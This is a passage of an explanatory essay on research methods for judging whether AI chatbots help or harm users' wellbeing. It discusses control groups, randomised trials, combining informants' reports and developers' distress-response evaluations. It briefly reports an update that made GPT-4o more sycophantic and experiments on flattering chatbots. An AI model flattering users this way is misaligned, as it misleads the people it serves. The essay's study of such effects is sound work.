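Following people over time can show which change came first, but it doesn't rule out a confounder. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less interaction with other people. Moving to a new town could produce the same pattern, since someone who has left her friends sees fewer people, talks to a chatbot more and is less happy.

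### Scores can improve without help

Before-and-after studies tend to make chatbots look good. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies, six of which had no comparison group. In the largest, a 2022 study of 10,387 American chatbot users aged 14 to 18, the average score on the WHO-5, a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, rose from 39.28 to 53.64. With so many participants, chance can't explain a rise of 14 points, but there are at least three other explanations that don't involve the chatbot.

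One is regression to the mean. People tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad, and an unusually low score is partly temporary, so the next is likely to be closer to normal. If two scores from the same person correlate at *r*, then on average

expected second score = usual average + *r* × (first score − usual average)

Suppose that the usual average for these adolescents is 60 and *r* is 0.6. We would then expect a group that starts at 39.28 to score about 47.6 next time, even if the chatbot had no effect. That eight-point rise is more than half of the rise the study found.

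Natural recovery is another explanation. Exams end, quarrels pass, and many episodes of depression lift within months. The adolescents completed assessments every six weeks, which left plenty of time for such recovery between them.

Dropout could add to the rise as well. Each adolescent in the analysis completed between two and five assessments, so anyone who left after the first one wasn't counted. Suppose 1,000 people start, and 500 improve by 20 points while the other 500 don't change, so the true average improvement is 10 points. If 300 of those who didn't change leave before the second assessment, the average improvement among the remaining 700 is about 14 points. Dropout can also hide a benefit when people stop using a chatbot because they feel better.

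Regression to the mean can make a chatbot seem to work best for the most unwell people. Graupensperger (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, evaluated a prototype made by his employer, Spring Health. The 125 adults had to have a minimum level of symptoms to join. After two weeks, their depression and anxiety scores had fallen by about a third of a standard deviation, and the predicted fall was larger for people who started with worse scores. That would also happen if the chatbot did nothing, because the highest scores tend to fall the most when people are measured again. Graupensperger treats the results as exploratory because the study had no comparison group.

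A comparison group shows how much people improve without the chatbot. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness gradually fell among people who talked to a chatbot every day and also among people who didn't. The paper suggests that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring. Researchers who had followed only the chatbot users would have credited the chatbot with the whole decline.

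Many studies of mental health chatbots still lack a control group. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) summarises 14 reviews of this research. One review covered 44,773 participants, of whom only 127 were in control groups.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Comparison groups are most informative when researchers assign people to them at random. Random assignment spreads bullied teenagers, people with few friends and people who are about to recover anyway about evenly between the groups, even if nobody has identified them. A later difference between the groups must come from the treatment, chance, or a problem after assignment, such as more people dropping out of one group.

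*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such trials of a general assistant. A team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran it as part of the same project as Phang and colleagues' study of voice mode. The trial included 981 adults with an average age of 40, most of whom had never used a companion chatbot. They agreed to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

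The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more emotionally expressive voice. They also randomised the subject of conversation, which could be anything the person liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal prompt (such as how historical events shaped technology). Together these made nine conditions.

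Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes: loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). The table gives the differences at the end of the trial, adjusted for starting scores and time spent. A dash means the paper highlights no significant difference.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
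|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice against text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal prompts against free choice | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (not randomised) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between conditions are tiny. If the figures are in scale points, as the paper's graphs suggest, a difference of 0.04 in loneliness is about a twentieth of the baseline standard deviation.

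These results are also less secure than the word "randomised" implies, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which the conditions affected. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was therefore keener than average for the text group but typical of the expressive-voice group. Adjusting for time means comparing different kinds of people, which randomisation was supposed to prevent. The researchers also took their baseline measure of emotional dependence after a week of use, so the baseline included any attachment that formed in the first few days.

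Across all conditions, people ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes a day, so the trial is no better than an observational study for this result. Adjusting for starting loneliness helps, but it doesn't account for what happened during the month. A man whose partner left him in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

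"Heavy" use is also relative. The study participant who used ChatGPT most averaged under 28 minutes a day, while the London girl talked to her chatbot for five hours a night.

The effects of voice and subject also varied with how long people used the chatbot. The advantages of voice shrank with longer use, and longer use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than longer use of text. Longer use with impersonal prompts was associated with more emotional dependence. These patterns suggest useful ideas for new trials, but here too people chose how long to use the chatbot.

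### What other trials have found

A 2025 trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that experts had trained for mental health treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. According to Ben Tappin's essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), symptoms of all three improved significantly more in the Therabot group. This result is encouraging for a specialised product but shows little about general assistants or companion apps, which aren't designed as treatment.

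Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 people who finished, about 78 in each group, they found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. A trial of that size would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

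In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. They adjusted the internal workings of the language model Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

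The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about six points out of 100, and more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They slightly improved mood after a conversation, but the benefit faded over the month. Emotional health at the end was the same with warm and cold versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional subjects ended up slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics.

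To see whether this was an actual harm, Kirk and colleagues compared these people with another 1,506 who had talked to the AI only once. A month of emotional conversations was no worse than one conversation, while a month of political ones seemed to help. But the researchers didn't randomise who joined which study, so this comparison is weaker than those within the main trial.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia gave 296 first-semester students one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another new student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot did no better than the journal, and that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a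 Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the student pairs had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. The earlier meeting, or a lack of memory in Sam, might have favoured the human partner.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Source of outcomes | People it can't speak for |
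|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Other ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Self-report, with logs of time spent | Minors; people who use chatbots for hours a day |
| Therabot | 210 adults with clinical-level symptoms | Waiting list | 4 weeks | Self-report | Minors; people without such symptoms |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults recruited online | Word games | 3 weeks | Self-report | Minors; people who dropped out |
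| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | Colder chatbots; political subjects | 4 weeks | Self-report and one behavioural test | Minors |
| UBC | 296 new university students | Another student; a journal | 2 weeks | Self-report | Schoolchildren; older adults |

None of these trials tested schoolchildren, and none focused on people with psychosis, mania or dementia. Researchers often exclude those at greatest risk, for good ethical reasons. Graupensperger turned away people with recent suicidal thoughts or serious mental illness and anyone in psychotherapy, and only 184 of the 3,406 people screened were eligible. A company that quotes such a study as evidence of safety is relying on results from people chosen partly because they were unlikely to come to harm.

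An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If one person in 100 got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the group average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the range that Kirk and colleagues found compatible with no effect. They looked for such a minority by comparing each person's liking for the chatbot with how sad they were to leave it. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, which may be an early sign of dependence but is not enough to diagnose it. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one.

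### When people know which group they are in

A dummy pill can keep patients in a drug trial from knowing which treatment they are getting, but people who talk to a chatbot for four weeks know that they are using it. Those who expect it to help may rate their mood more generously, and people on a waiting list may feel worse because they know they are missing out. Tappin cites research suggesting that waiting lists can worsen symptoms. Both effects would make Therabot look better than it is.

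Expectations matter most when researchers ask directly whether the chatbot helped. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported better effects from it on their relationships, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.71. But their scores on a general questionnaire about social health were not significantly related to how humanlike they found it. It is therefore safer to ask everyone the same questions about their lives, without mentioning the chatbot, than to ask whether it helped.

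Comparing two versions of a chatbot also helps, because both groups use a chatbot and may not know how the other version behaves. People can still notice features of their own version. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people whose chatbot had a memory rated its memory 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 33 for the others.

A blinded rater is an interviewer who assesses people without knowing which group they are in. The rater has no reason to favour the chatbot, but still depends partly on what people say. One remark about "my chatbot" can also reveal the group. Researchers can ask participants not to mention the chatbot, then have the raters guess each person's group after the assessments. If the raters are right much more than half the time in a trial with two equal groups, the blinding has failed.

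Researchers can also check self-reports against behaviour. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The 44% who did reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (66 against 36 out of 100), which suggests that the reports reflected real feeling. But users of the warm versions were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye than users of the cold ones, so this test only partly supports the questionnaire results.

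Chat logs can't be the main outcome in a trial with a chatbot-free group, because that group has none. Researchers need a record that both groups produce, such as school attendance or sleep times from a wristband. In Yang and colleagues' review, one trial of 2,671 adolescent girls in China tested a chatbot that advised parents on vaccination against human papillomavirus. Its outcome was either a verified vaccination, which doesn't depend on a parent's opinion of the chatbot, or a scheduled appointment. This outcome was 3.85 times as likely with the chatbot as with usual care.

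### The choice of comparison

Tappin uses experiments from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, since published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, to show how much the choice of comparison matters. People spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount with GPT-3 and with the stranger, and didn't fall in the other two groups. A company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot reduces loneliness more than YouTube does, and a critic could reply that talking to a stranger works about as well.

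Another of those experiments found that a chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did, but the Canadian students gained no more from Sam than from a journal. The different timing may explain this, since a chatbot could relieve loneliness for an hour without making someone less lonely after two weeks.

Comparing a chatbot with no help at all makes sense for someone who would otherwise wait months for treatment, but not for a teenager who would otherwise have talked to her sister. A friend is a harder standard to meet, and trials with strangers only approximate it, because a stranger doesn't know the person and won't be there next year. When people want facts, a search engine is a sensible comparison. Tappin cites experiments in which people who looked into crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up about as accurate as those who searched the web, and both groups were more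 accurate than people who did neither. The corresponding test for vulnerable users would be whether someone with an eating disorder finds more dangerous advice in a chat than in a search.

Few studies compare a chatbot with a therapist. Tieu and colleagues summarise a review of 13 studies of mental health chatbots, only one of which used traditional therapy as the comparison. Publicity for Therabot suggested that it rivalled human therapy, but its trial had no group treated by a human therapist.

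For a company deciding what to release, the most useful comparison is often with a safer model, but even that comparison needs care. Tappin points out that in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, the less flattering model had instructions to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiments don't show that a flattering chatbot is worse than a loyal friend, who may also say that the user was right.

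Lawmakers also have to choose what to compare the AI's effect with. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm by leading people to take decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". According to Tappin, neither the law nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means with no AI, with a different version of the same AI or with some other source of advice.

To choose a realistic comparison, researchers have to find out what chatbot use replaces. Diaries can show whether an evening with a chatbot took the place of sleep, television or time with friends. The answer may change as more people use AI, because friends who are using chatbots themselves may be less available.

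### When a trial isn't possible

Researchers can't ethically assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot they expect to make her worse, and trials of a few hundred people are too small to detect rare harms. They can instead study the effects of changes that companies and users make anyway.

In a staged rollout, everyone gets a new feature, but at different times. Suppose a company builds a prompt that suggests stopping after an hour of late-night chat. It could switch this on for a random half of accounts in March and for the rest in May, then compare the two halves in April. The order has to be random because users who volunteer to go first may already be trying to cut down.

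A company can also randomise which safety feature each user gets without planning to give everyone the same one. This is justified when nobody knows which version is better. A chatbot that responds to despair only with a helpline number might save lives, but the response might also feel like a rejection and lead people to stop talking about their despair. A trial could compare this response with one that gives the number and continues the conversation, with rules for stopping early if either group does worse. The trial would need to follow people outside the app, since some may move to another service.

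Sudden changes to a model can serve as natural experiments, in which events separate people into groups without researchers assigning them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. Researchers could compare ChatGPT users before and after such a change with people who used a different assistant over the same period:

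estimated effect = change among affected users − change among unaffected users

If average sleep fell from 7.0 to 6.6 hours among the affected users and from 7.1 to 6.9 among the others, the estimated effect would be −0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2 hours. This subtracts the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as exams or a heatwave. It assumes that sleep would have changed equally in both groups without the update, which is more believable if it had moved in parallel for months beforehand. An update that lasts only days can't show the effect of months of flattery.

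Finally, researchers can compare periods when a person uses the chatbot with periods when the same person doesn't. This removes confounders that stay the same, such as a family history of bipolar disorder, but not those that change from day to day. A girl who has quarrelled with a friend may both talk to a chatbot until late and sleep badly because of the quarrel, so the chatbot would look harmful even if it had comforted her.

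Randomly choosing the nights without a chatbot would solve that problem but create others. The effects of one night may carry over to the next, and someone attached to a chatbot may feel worse without it only because she misses it. Several weeks off would give that feeling time to pass. Researchers have run experiments of this kind by asking people to deactivate their social media accounts.

The method works best for things that change quickly, such as sleep or mood. It can't show what caused an episode of mania that lasts for weeks, and nobody would have given the London girl her chatbot back to see whether she fell ill again. But researchers could test in healthy adult volunteers whether long late-night chats shorten sleep, which is one way her chatbot might have contributed to her illness.

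## What should an evaluator do when the sources disagree?

Even a well-designed trial can produce conflicting reports. Users given the chatbot may report less loneliness than the comparison group, while their parents report no difference.

Before deciding whom to believe, the evaluator should check that the sources answered the same question. In *Whose School Is Safe?*, a comparison of 63 education systems, children rated whether they felt safe at school, teachers rated their own safety and the school's security policies, and principals rated how much of a problem fights and intimidation were. Low agreement among them could reflect different viewpoints, different topics or error. A chatbot study has the same problem if it compares a questionnaire about the past two weeks with a classifier that flags a single message.

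### Three positions on disagreement

If the sources did answer the same question, an evaluator could treat one source as the standard. The best argument for this is that researchers who choose their measure in advance can't measure five outcomes and then advertise whichever looks best. *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants’ Reports* (De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers running a trial often choose one primary outcome in advance, usually reported by one type of informant.

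The main objection is that the choice of source can decide the result. De Los Reyes and Epkins (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, argue that assessment can't rest on a single "gold standard" instrument. The best source also depends on the question. *The contribution of parent and youth information to identify mental health disorders* warns clinicians that adolescents have a limited ability to report their hyperactivity and behavioural problems, but they are well placed to report their dread. Giannakopoulos and Prassou (2026), in *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence*, reviewed 30 reports on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and advise against treating any one informant as generally more accurate.

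An evaluator can also treat disagreement as error and reduce it by averaging the reports. De Los Reyes and colleagues quote the psychologists Brent Roberts and Avshalom Caspi, who compare two people's ratings to a questionnaire with only two questions. Their remedy for low agreement is "Use more judges". If any two judges' ratings correlate at 0.28, the usual average for people in different roles, the formula for adding questions to a scale gives the average of two judges' ratings a reliability of 0.44. With five judges the reliability would be 0.66, and with ten it would be 0.80.

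Few chatbot users have ten people who know them well. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge, and ten relatives who see a girl only at Sunday lunch will all miss the same things. An average can also hide severe distress that appears in only one setting. A girl whose distress is 9 out of 10 in her chats and 1 out of 10 at home has the same average as someone who scores 5 in both.

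The third position treats disagreement as information about where a problem shows and to whom. One argument for it is that random error is too small to explain the disagreement. If two questionnaires each had a reliability of 0.8 and measured the same thing, they would correlate at about 0.8, far above 0.28. This doesn't rule out bias, but some experiments point to real differences in behaviour. *Introduction to the Special Section* (De Los Reyes, 2011) describes a study in which researchers watched 327 children aged 3 to 5 with a parent and with an unfamiliar examiner. Disruptive behaviour with the parent predicted which children only the parents had rated as disruptive, and disruptive behaviour with the examiner predicted which children only the teachers had rated that way.

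Thinking harder about a question doesn't necessarily make people's answers more alike. In an experiment that De Los Reyes and colleagues describe, researchers trained mothers and adolescents to consider particular settings, such as parties, when reporting how much the mother knew about the adolescent's activities. Their answers differed more with the training than without it.

A gap between two reports can predict something that neither report predicts alone. De Los Reyes describes families in which parents consistently rated their monitoring of their children more favorably than the children did. Two years later, those children reported more delinquency than children in families without a consistent gap.

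The main objection to this position is that people can invent a meaning for any disagreement after the fact. A mother who is wrong about her son can produce the same gap between reports as one who sees a different side of him.

Many researchers justify questioning several people by pointing out that each has a different perspective, but then analyse the answers as if every difference were an error. De Los Reyes and colleagues call this inconsistency the "Grand Discrepancy".

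### The "either" and "both" rules

The simplest way to combine sources is to turn each report into a yes or no. Under the "either" rule, a user counts as harmed if at least one source reports harm. Under the "both" rule, two sources must report it. *Intergenerational transmission of child maltreatment using a multi-informant multi-generation family design* points out that both rules discard information about how severe or long-lasting a problem is.

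Suppose that a parent's report and a log classifier each detect 60% of harmed users and correctly clear 90% of the others. Suppose also that they are independent. This means that, among harmed users, a detection by one source makes a detection by the other neither more nor less likely, and that the same is true of false alarms among unharmed users. Then

"either" detects 1 − (0.40 × 0.40) = 84% and clears 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

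"both" detects 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% and clears 1 − (0.10 × 0.10) = 99%

The table applies these figures to 10,000 users, of whom 500 have been harmed.

| Rule | Harmed users found | Harmed users missed | Unharmed users flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Apparent rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 300 | 200 | 950 | 24% | 12.5% |
| Either | 420 | 80 | 1,805 | 19% | 22.25% |
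| Both | 180 | 320 | 95 | 65% | 2.75% |

"Either" suits urgent screening, because it misses only 80 harmed users. But four in five of its flags are wrong, so a flag should lead to a response that does little damage if the flag is mistaken, such as a private conversation with a trained person. A flag would be a poor basis for calling the police.

To estimate prevalence, it is better to start with "both", counting harm only when both sources report it, because false alarms would otherwise outnumber real cases when harm is uncommon. The raw figure is still wrong. It is too low at 2.75% when 5% of users were harmed, and would be too high at 1.35% if only 1% had been.

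If the accuracy figures were exactly right, the correction formula for classifiers would recover the true rate of 5% whichever rule the evaluator used. If each source correctly clears 88% of unharmed users instead of the assumed 90%, the corrected estimate rises to 10.2% under "either" but only 6.2% under "both". The "both" estimate is more sensitive to errors in the assumed detection rate. If each source detects 50% of harmed users instead of the assumed 60%, the estimate falls to 3.4% under "both" and 4.3% under "either". An evaluator should therefore publish a range of estimates based on plausible accuracy figures.

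### When one source has informed the other

These calculations fail if the parent learned of the problem from an automatic alert. If every parent simply repeats the alert, the two sources agree perfectly but the parents add no evidence, so both rules detect 60% and clear 90%, the same as the classifier alone.

Suppose instead that half the parents repeat the alert and the other half judge for themselves as accurately as before. "Both" now detects more harmed users (48%), but it also flags about 523 unharmed users instead of 95, so only 31% of its flags are correct. "Either" detects 72% of harmed users instead of 84%, because the parents who repeat the alert miss every harmed user the classifier misses.

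Sources can also miss the same users without communicating. A teenager who hides her distress from her parents may also hide it on a questionnaire, in which case the "either" rule will miss more harmed users than the simple calculation suggests.

The best remedy is to question parents before they receive an alert. When that isn't possible, the evaluator should record what each person knew and when they learned it. When Giannakopoulos and Prassou judged the quality of studies, they checked whether informants had seen one another's ratings. A parent who checks on her daughter because of an alert and finds her awake at 3 a.m. adds a new observation, but a clinician who writes down the parent's account of the alert does not.

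### Extracting what the reports share

A latent variable model keeps the full scores instead of reducing them to yes or no. It estimates a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as distress, from what several reports have in common. Each source's score has two parts:

score = loading × shared quantity + everything specific to that source

If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two sources equals the product of their loadings. Three sources therefore provide enough information to work out all three loadings. Suppose that distress scores correlate at 0.28 between users and parents, 0.35 between users and friends, and 0.20 between parents and friends. Then

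user's loading = √(0.28 × 0.35 ÷ 0.20) = 0.7

Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, built a model of wellbeing from self-ratings and informants' ratings. The method gives 0.4 for parents and 0.5 for friends, so the model relies most on the users' own ratings.

Such models also assume that the sources report independently. If parents and friends discuss the users with each other and the correlation between their reports rises to 0.40, the users' loading falls to about 0.5 and the friends' rises to about 0.7. The model then gives the friends' reports the most weight, although the friends know no more about the users' distress than before.

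A bigger limitation is that the model sets aside information found in only one source. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist. A model that estimated what her chat log and her therapist's assessment had in common would treat most of that evidence as a quirk of the log.

### Choosing sources that see different things

Kraemer, Measelle and colleagues (2003), in *A New Approach to Integrating Data From Multiple Informants in Psychiatric Assessment*, argue that choosing the right set of informants matters more than having many of them. The weaknesses of one should cancel out against the strengths of another. Their method has three steps:

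1. List the settings in which the problem might show differently, such as home and school, and the perspectives from which people might report it, such as the child's own and someone else's.
2. Choose informants so that researchers can compare settings from the same perspective and perspectives in the same setting. Two settings and two perspectives require at least three informants.
3. Have each informant rate the same characteristic independently, then apply principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated combinations of the scores that account for as much of the variation as possible.

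If the informants were well chosen, the first combination of their reports captures what they all see, and the others capture differences between settings and between perspectives. A mother, a father and a teacher are a common but poor choice, because the teacher sees the child in a different setting and is also outside the family. If her report differs from the parents' reports, researchers can't tell which of these differences explains it.

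For a chatbot, the two settings could be inside the chat and away from it. The user could report on both, a parent on life away from the chat, and trained readers on the log. Suppose that all three use the same distress scale, on which 0 is average, and that the user scores 0.5, the parent's rating is −0.5 and the readers' rating is 1.5. With simple equal weights,

overall distress = (0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5

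difference between settings = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0

difference between perspectives = 0.5 − (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0

This user is somewhat more distressed than average and shows it much more in the chat than at home. Her own rating matches the average of the other two ratings. A real analysis would estimate the weights from many users. It would also have to account for the readers' ratings not being fully independent of hers, since the readers see only what she chose to type.

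*Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* tested the approach with 134 adolescents aged 14 and 15. The adolescents and their parents filled in matching questionnaires, as did strangers who had watched videos of the adolescents talking to unfamiliar peers. The score for what all three shared correlated at 0.51 with trained observers' ratings of social anxiety, compared with 0.24 for the setting score and 0.02 for the perspective score. The method predicts this pattern, because the observers had watched the adolescents away from home and weren't reporting on themselves. But the observers had rated the same conversations that the strangers saw, which probably strengthened the correlation for setting.

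### Predicting the disagreement in advance

De Los Reyes and colleagues' Operations Triad Model is a procedure for interpreting disagreement between sources, with three possible results. In converging operations, the reports lead to the same conclusion. In diverging operations, they differ because the behaviour varies, for example between home and school. In compensating operations, they differ because of faults or mismatches in the measurement.

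The researcher works through these steps:

1. Before collecting data, predict whether the reports will agree and, if not, why.
2. If the prediction is agreement, set a threshold for it. In a trial, this could be that at least eight of ten outcome measures favour the treatment.
3. If the prediction is a meaningful difference, check that each report is reliable and valid and that the informants answered matching questions. Then test whether the gap between them follows the behaviour in question.
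4. If the prediction fails, look for unreliable reports, invalid reports or mismatched methods. If these explain the gap, discard the bad reports or use a method that extracts what the sound ones share.

A chatbot study might predict that parents will report less distress than their children because some children struggle mainly at school. If that explanation is right, the gap should be widest for the pupils whom an independent observer sees struggling there. If it isn't widest for them, the researchers shouldn't look for another meaningful explanation in the same data. De Los Reyes and colleagues insist on this rule, which is a good answer to the objection that people can explain away any disagreement.

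The procedure is harder to apply after a crisis, when nobody has made a prediction, or to one person, for whom there is no group pattern to test. *The contribution of parent and youth information to identify mental health disorders* suggests that clinicians adapt it by forming hypotheses about why a patient's informants disagree and then collecting information to test them. Martel, Markon and Smith, in *Research Review*, call for researchers to use outside evidence, such as how an illness develops or responds to treatment, to check sophisticated ways of combining reports.

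### Faulty question or real difference?

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works the same way for different groups of people. Researchers usually test it in stages. They check whether the same questions belong together in each group, then whether each question is an equally strong sign of what the questionnaire measures in each group, and finally whether people from different groups with the same underlying level would give the same answers.

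Parents' and adolescents' reports often fail some part of this test. *Parent–adolescent discrepancies in perceptions of parental warmth* found that mothers and adolescents gave different weight to a question about caring and encouraging thoughts. In *Assessing Adolescent Functioning from Different Perspectives*, 70% of the questions failed the final stage. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* concluded that teachers' average rating on one scale couldn't be compared directly with parents'.

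Without such tests, a difference between parents' and children's averages may show only that they interpret the questions differently. But the tests assume that what distinguishes the groups is unrelated to what the questionnaire measures. That assumption is reasonable when checking whether an entrance exam is fair to applicants of different races, but doubtful for parents and teachers, whom researchers question because they see the child in different places.

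Suppose many girls are silent at home but talkative at school. Parents will agree with "She hardly speaks" more often than teachers will, even when their ratings of the girls' distress are otherwise the same. The test will flag the question as faulty, and a researcher who removes it will lose the best evidence of where the girls withdraw. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* similarly criticizes this use of the tests for treating whatever only one informant reports as a measurement fault. Some critics want researchers to stop applying the tests to informants' disagreements altogether.

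That seems too strict, because people sometimes interpret questions differently. The test can show that a question works differently for parents and teachers, but not why. Before removing the question, researchers should observe some of the girls in both places. Giannakopoulos and Prassou point out that a low correlation between informants isn't enough to show that a question is faulty either.

### Four disagreements about a chatbot

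Suppose a girl reports that a chatbot has made her less lonely, and her father reports that she has become withdrawn. Both may be right, if the chatbot comforts her but takes up time she used to spend with him. She may also have withdrawn before she started using it, or only from her parents, as many teenagers do. Or she may be exaggerating the benefit because she fears losing the app.

The most useful next observation would come from a friend or teacher who hasn't heard the father's account. If the girl is still sociable elsewhere, the withdrawal is probably limited to home. If she has dropped her friends too, the evaluator should check whether she began cancelling plans before her first message to the chatbot. If she did, the chatbot can't have started the withdrawal, though it may have prolonged it. To find out whether she is exaggerating, the evaluator could ask her to keep a short private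 diary of her loneliness, after promising that she won't lose the app because of her answers.

When a log contains crisis talk but the user's questionnaire is normal, a trained person should contact the user promptly, before the evaluator works out why the sources disagree. The messages may be fiction or someone else's writing on a shared account, or a classifier may have mislabeled them. The user may also have hidden the crisis on the questionnaire, or it may have begun after she filled it in.

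The messages around the flagged one can often show that it was part of a story or that someone else wrote it. If they don't, the trained person should ask the user privately about that day, including whether she thought about suicide. If she says the crisis began after she completed the questionnaire, both sources may have been accurate. If she says it was already under way, the evaluator should ask why she didn't report it. A denial doesn't rule out a crisis, because someone who concealed one on the questionnaire may also conceal it in person.

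In a third case, the parent sees nothing wrong but the user reports distress. The distress may not be visible, or it may occur mostly at school or during chats. The parent may have noticed changes but not thought them serious. The user may have answered carelessly or on an unusually bad day.

Here the evaluator could ask the user to rate her distress every evening for two weeks and note where she was when it was worst. Ratings that stay high would rule out a single bad day, and the notes would show whether the distress occurs only when the parent isn't there. Meanwhile, the parent could count late nights and missed meals. If the parent records many of both, the signs were visible and the parent had a higher threshold for concern. If there are few, the distress is probably hidden at home. The evaluator should take the user's report seriously while collecting these records.

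A clinician may record that a man is getting worse while he reports that he is satisfied with the chatbot. He may enjoy its company while his illness worsens for other reasons. He may not recognize that he is ill, as people with mania often don't, or he may be protecting the chatbot from criticism. The clinician may also be wrong, after seeing him on one bad day or relying on a worried relative's account.

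Suppose a user is satisfied with a chatbot, but his clinician reports that he has declined. A second clinician who hasn't read the first one's notes could check whether he has. The evaluator could also ask him about facts that others can verify, such as how long he slept and whether he collected his medicine, and compare his answers with wristband data and pharmacy records. If he reports eight hours' sleep and the wristband recorded three, his satisfaction may reflect poor insight into his condition or an attempt to hide it. But if he describes his decline accurately and still values the chatbot, he and the clinician may agree on the facts and disagree about what matters in his life. More measurement won't resolve that disagreement, so the evaluator should report both the decline and his satisfaction.

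## What would a valid wellbeing evaluation of a deployed assistant need?

AI companies regularly test how their assistants respond to vulnerable users, but the scores they publish mainly measure the quality of the replies. A good score doesn't show whether a user's life got better or worse.

### What developers test now

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had improved how GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, replied to people in distress. A language model graded the replies of the new version and an earlier one in more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Clinicians separately compared the new version with the older GPT-4o.

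| Area | Compliant replies, earlier GPT-5 | Compliant replies, updated GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The 92% comes from cases that OpenAI picked because they were likely to produce bad replies, so it doesn't measure the share of real conversations that go well. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Picking cases this way can also make a new model look better than it is. If two models each fail one time in five at random, and a developer collects the conversations in which the old one failed, the new one will succeed in 80% of them without being any better. Running the old model again on the same cases removes this effect of chance, but the cases may still overrepresent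 the old model's weaknesses.

"Compliant" also has a narrow meaning. OpenAI explains in a technical supplement that its main measure checks whether a reply contains anything its policies disallow, so a reply can pass even if it would help no one.

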